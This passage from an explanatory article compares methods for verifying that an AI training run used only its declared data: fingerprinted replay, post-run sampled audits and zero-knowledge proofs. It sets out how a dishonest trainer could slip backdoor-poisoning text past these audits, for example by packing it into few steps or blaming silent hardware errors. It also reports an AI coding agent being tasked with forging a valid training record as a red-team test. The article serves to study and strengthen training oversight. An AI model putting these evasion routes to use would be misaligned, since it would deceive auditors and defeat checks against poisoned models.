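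If a row has two weights, 2 and 1, and the single direction is (0.6, 0.8), the fingerprint is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Changing either weight alone changes the fingerprint. To keep it at 2, a trainer has to subtract 0.3 from the second weight for every 0.4 added to the first, for example by changing the weights to 2.4 and 0.7.

With l random directions, the fingerprint of a row consists of l such sums. A change δ to the row goes undetected if δQ = 0, which is a set of l equations. If δ affects l weights or fewer, there are at most as many unknowns as equations. Because the directions are random, the equations are almost certainly independent, and the only solution is no change. An undetected change must therefore affect at least l + 1 weights. For a row of 2,000 weights and a fingerprint 5% as long, l is 100, so the change must affect at least 101 weights.

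This check covers every step, and it rules out one of the ways of adding data that Choi and colleagues left open. If the trainer runs an extra batch without recording it, the next recorded step starts from weights that differ from those at the end of the previous recorded step, and the check fails. To pass, the trainer has to include the undeclared questions in a recorded step.

The fingerprints offer no such protection inside a recorded step. Suppose the trainer adds ten test questions to the batch and declares the batch without them. The fingerprints before and after the step still match the weights, and the next step begins where this one ended. The only false claim is that the declared batch led from one set of weights to the other, and only a replay can test it. The fingerprints therefore limit where the trainer can insert a handful of questions, but they do not raise the share of steps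 that are replayed.

### Searching the record without the texts

The hashes of the batch include a rolling hash of every run of L consecutive tokens. With tokens numbered t₁, t₂ and so on, a base a and a large prime number P, the hash of the first run is

t₁ × aᴸ⁻¹ + t₂ × aᴸ⁻² + … + t_L, reduced to its remainder after division by P.

For example, with L = 3 and a = 10, the tokens 5, 3, 7 hash to 537. If the next token is 2, the software subtracts 500, multiplies by 10 and adds 2 to get 372, the hash of 3, 7, 2, so it doesn't have to compute the hash of each run from scratch.

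A verifier can hash a benchmark question in the same way and look for the resulting hashes in the record. The trainer can keep the training texts confidential while outsiders search them for exact passages, which hashes of whole documents would not allow them to do.

Like other exact searches, this one can miss a question if a single token changes. Liu and Sharma's example code sets L to 32. A 50-token question then contains 19 runs of 32 tokens. All of them include the 19th to 32nd tokens, so changing any one of those 14 tokens removes every match. The search can't find questions shorter than 32 tokens unless the verifier also knows the text around them.

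Liu and Sharma say their system can check for both the presence and the absence of a text. But the hashes come from the batches the trainer declares. If a benchmark question's hashes are missing, the verifier can conclude only that the trainer did not declare the question in that wording. The verifier has to rely on the replays to detect whether the trainer used it anyway.

### Near-certain detection of scattered text

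Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The slowdown of at most 19% mentioned earlier occurred when the program replayed 1% of the steps. Two GPUs shared the model, so much of the copying could happen while they exchanged data. GPU memory use rose by at most 11%.

They also simulated trainers who added, removed or replaced text, in very small to large amounts. The system detected the changes with near certainty at every amount they considered enough for an effective poisoning attack, in which someone plants texts to make a model misbehave. Its detection rates almost exactly matched the theoretical predictions. The full-state audit of Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia was far slower.

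The memorization tests of Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect additions in this comparison or in their own experiments, but their protocol also includes replay.

The simulation spread the added text evenly over the run, which makes random replay much more likely to detect it. The chance of replaying an altered step depends on how many steps were altered rather than how much text was added. A graph of detection rate against tokens inserted therefore can't show the detection rate for a trainer who puts the same tokens into a few steps.

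### What the theorem guarantees

An appendix to the paper gives a formal bound for a trainer who falsifies at least k steps:

chance that the verifier accepts ≤ ε̄ᵏ.

Here ε̄ is the greatest chance that one falsified step can have of passing. Leaving out the negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography, it is the larger of

1 − p and 1 − p × g/M,

where M is the number of weights in the model and g is the smallest number that a change must affect to escape the fingerprint.

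The second expression is always larger in practice, and very close to 1. With M = 100 million, g = 101 and p = 1%, a falsified step has at most a 99.999999% chance of passing. Even for 299 falsified steps, the theorem guarantees a detection probability of only about 0.0003%.

This worst case assumes a trainer skilful enough to change the weights without changing the fingerprint, and to record the optimizer state that the declared batch would have produced. A replay could then expose the change only if the one weight it picks at random was among those altered. A trainer who simply adds questions to a batch also changes AdamW's running averages, which the replay compares in full. Each altered step therefore passes with probability 1 − p, and the chance of detecting at least one of k altered steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as before.

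Liu and Sharma tried to construct such a hidden change by altering a finished model with 100 million weights. They optimized it to behave differently on chosen texts while keeping its fingerprint, and restricted some of the changes to directions that the fingerprint should not register. The fingerprint still flagged every altered model they plotted. This result is encouraging but not a guarantee, because the model was small and the experiment did not test changes hidden inside individual training steps.

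### From 250 documents to five questions

The amounts of text that Liu and Sharma consider effective for poisoning come from research on backdoors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as the models and datasets grew. Co-authors Davies and Gal (2025), in a post with the same title, put the number at as few as 250.

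If a trainer puts each of 250 documents into a different step, replaying 1% of the steps has a 92% chance of exposing the trainer. The chance falls to 22% if the trainer packs ten documents into each of 25 steps, though packing might weaken the backdoor.

The table below extends the calculation to other numbers of steps. It assumes that p is 1%, that the program draws each step independently, and that replaying an altered step always exposes it. The last column gives the average number of complete training runs a trainer would need to get one accepted.

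| Altered steps | Chance of detection | Runs needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.7 |
| 250 | 92% | 12 |
| 299 | 95% | 20 |
| 458 | 99% | 100 |

The bottom row is the case where Liu and Sharma's figure of 100 runs holds. A trainer who alters only ten steps would usually succeed on the first run.

Replaying a larger share of steps helps, and this design makes that easier than one that needs stored checkpoints. The program already records every step and copies the state, so each additional replay takes little more compute than the step itself. For example, replaying all of the last 1,000 steps of a 31,000-step run would add about 3% to the training compute.

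Accidental hardware errors are a further problem for very large runs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite rates of about one silent error, in which a chip returns a wrong result without warning, per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, at roughly 10 million GPU-hours, would have 100 to 1,000 of these errors. If each one spoiled a different step, replaying a random 1% of steps would include at least one spoiled step in 63% of honest runs with 100 errors and in nearly all honest runs with 1,000.

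A verifier couldn't reject such a run for a single mismatch, and a dishonest trainer could blame a faulty chip. Comparing the original and replayed weights by their loss on benchmark questions might distinguish cheating from a fault, since a random fault is unlikely to make the model better at exactly those questions. The recording program would then have to save both versions of the weights whenever a replay failed, rather than just the fingerprint and one weight.

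### A program the trainer must not tamper with

In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the verifier replays segments on hardware they trust. Training Witnesses runs the replays on the trainer's own machines, so the verifier has to trust the recording program instead. If the trainer could make that program sign false records, the chain would prove nothing.

Liu and Sharma use white-box cryptography to protect the part of the program that holds the keys. This technique scrambles software so that someone who can inspect and run it still can't extract its secrets. They assume that the trainer cannot forge this part, copy its code elsewhere or modify it undetected. Their formal proof allows for a stronger safeguard, a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, but the fast version they measured uses the scrambled program.

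Liu and Sharma don't claim that this protection is exhaustively secure. The recording software shares a Python environment with the trainer's code, and they describe the barriers between them as best-effort. To test the protection, they asked an AI coding agent running the model Kimi K3 to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit. The agent's failure is only weak evidence that a company with skilled engineers, full control of the machines and months to prepare would also fail.

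The system also depends on the rule that an abandoned run counts as a rejection. Large runs often stop because of hardware failures, so the rule must let an honest run resume without giving the trainer a second draw for the same step. The verifier must know the starting weights too. Liu and Sharma make no claim about what earlier training left in those weights, so a model contaminated before the recorded run would pass.

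### Drawing the sample after the run

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a newer system for fine-tuning, does not rely on a protected program. An auditor draws the steps to replay only after the trainer has sealed the record of the whole run, and replays them on the auditor's own hardware. The reference design uses a public source of random numbers for the draw, but the tested prototype generated its own.

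The auditor needs saved states, and saving them is practical because the system fine-tunes with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The trainer saves a checkpoint every five steps, and each checkpoint needs to contain only the additional weights and their optimizer state.

Xia and colleagues derive the same sampling formula. If an auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the chance of catching at least one bad step is 5% when there is one, 22.83% when there are five and 40.85% when there are ten. Replaying from a checkpoint raises these chances, because the auditor also re-runs the steps that lead up to each chosen one. With five bad steps, the chance of re-running at least one of them rises to 55%.

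The extra coverage also takes more compute. In a test with a 7-billion-weight model, the trainer falsified two reports and skipped one update in a 100-step run, and the auditor drew ten steps to check. The auditor found a false report at the eighth, after replaying 34 steps and about 145 seconds into the audit. Training had taken 363 seconds, so the audit took about 40% as long as training, even though it was set to sample only 10% of the steps and stopped early.

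Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using bfloat16 and matching hardware and software. For the 7-billion-weight model, recording the steps and using the settings needed for exact replay added 13.4% to 49.9% to training time, with larger increases for longer texts. Exact replay makes a sensitivity close to 1 realistic for fine-tuning models of that size, at least when the auditor can obtain the same type of GPU.

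Xia and colleagues also try to improve on random sampling. They rank steps by how unusual their reported loss change and weight update size are, then draw about 80% of the sample from the top 15%. In their 200-step runs, the top 15% contained three of the five steps in which the trainer had quadrupled the learning rate, but it contained none of the five skipped updates in two runs and only one in the third.

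They did not insert undeclared text in these runs. Ten questions in a large batch would probably change the update by 1% or less, so there is little reason to expect the ranking to pick them out. A trainer who knows the rule could also choose steps that look ordinary. If none of five altered steps is in the top group, a ranking-based sample of 10 steps out of 200 has a 5.2% chance of choosing one directly, compared with 22.8% for a uniform draw. Uniform sampling therefore seems safer for detecting a few inserted questions.

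### Proving every step

Cryptographic proofs covering every step would make sampling unnecessary. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that an update used the committed data and weights, which can be combined into a single certificate for a whole run. The proofs are zero-knowledge, so the verifier can confirm the claim without seeing the data or the weights. Even one undeclared question would make the proof for that step fail.

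Such proofs exist for LoRA fine-tuning. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report that proving a step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds and checking the final certificate took less than 0.2 seconds. Their system replaces the usual arithmetic with simplified calculations that are easier to prove, so the trainer has to accept slightly different results.

Verifying the pretraining of a large model is much further off. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would verify the calculations GPUs perform, but they have not built it. An auditor would also challenge randomly chosen steps, and the proof of each step would check 4,605 random entries from each large multiplication. If 1% of the entries were wrong, a sample of that size would almost certainly include at least one of them, by the same formula that applies to steps.

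They don't propose proving every step because, by their estimates, it would take too long. Proving one training step of Llama 3.1 405B would require about 26 trillion elementary checks, and they assume that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs can prove about a billion per second. That comes to roughly seven hours per step, or about 25 years for a run of 31,000 steps.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list thirteen open problems. They consider proving backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, the riskiest of these. Nobody has yet done it for a full language model in the number formats that GPUs use, and a fundamental obstacle to it would force a redesign of the protocol.
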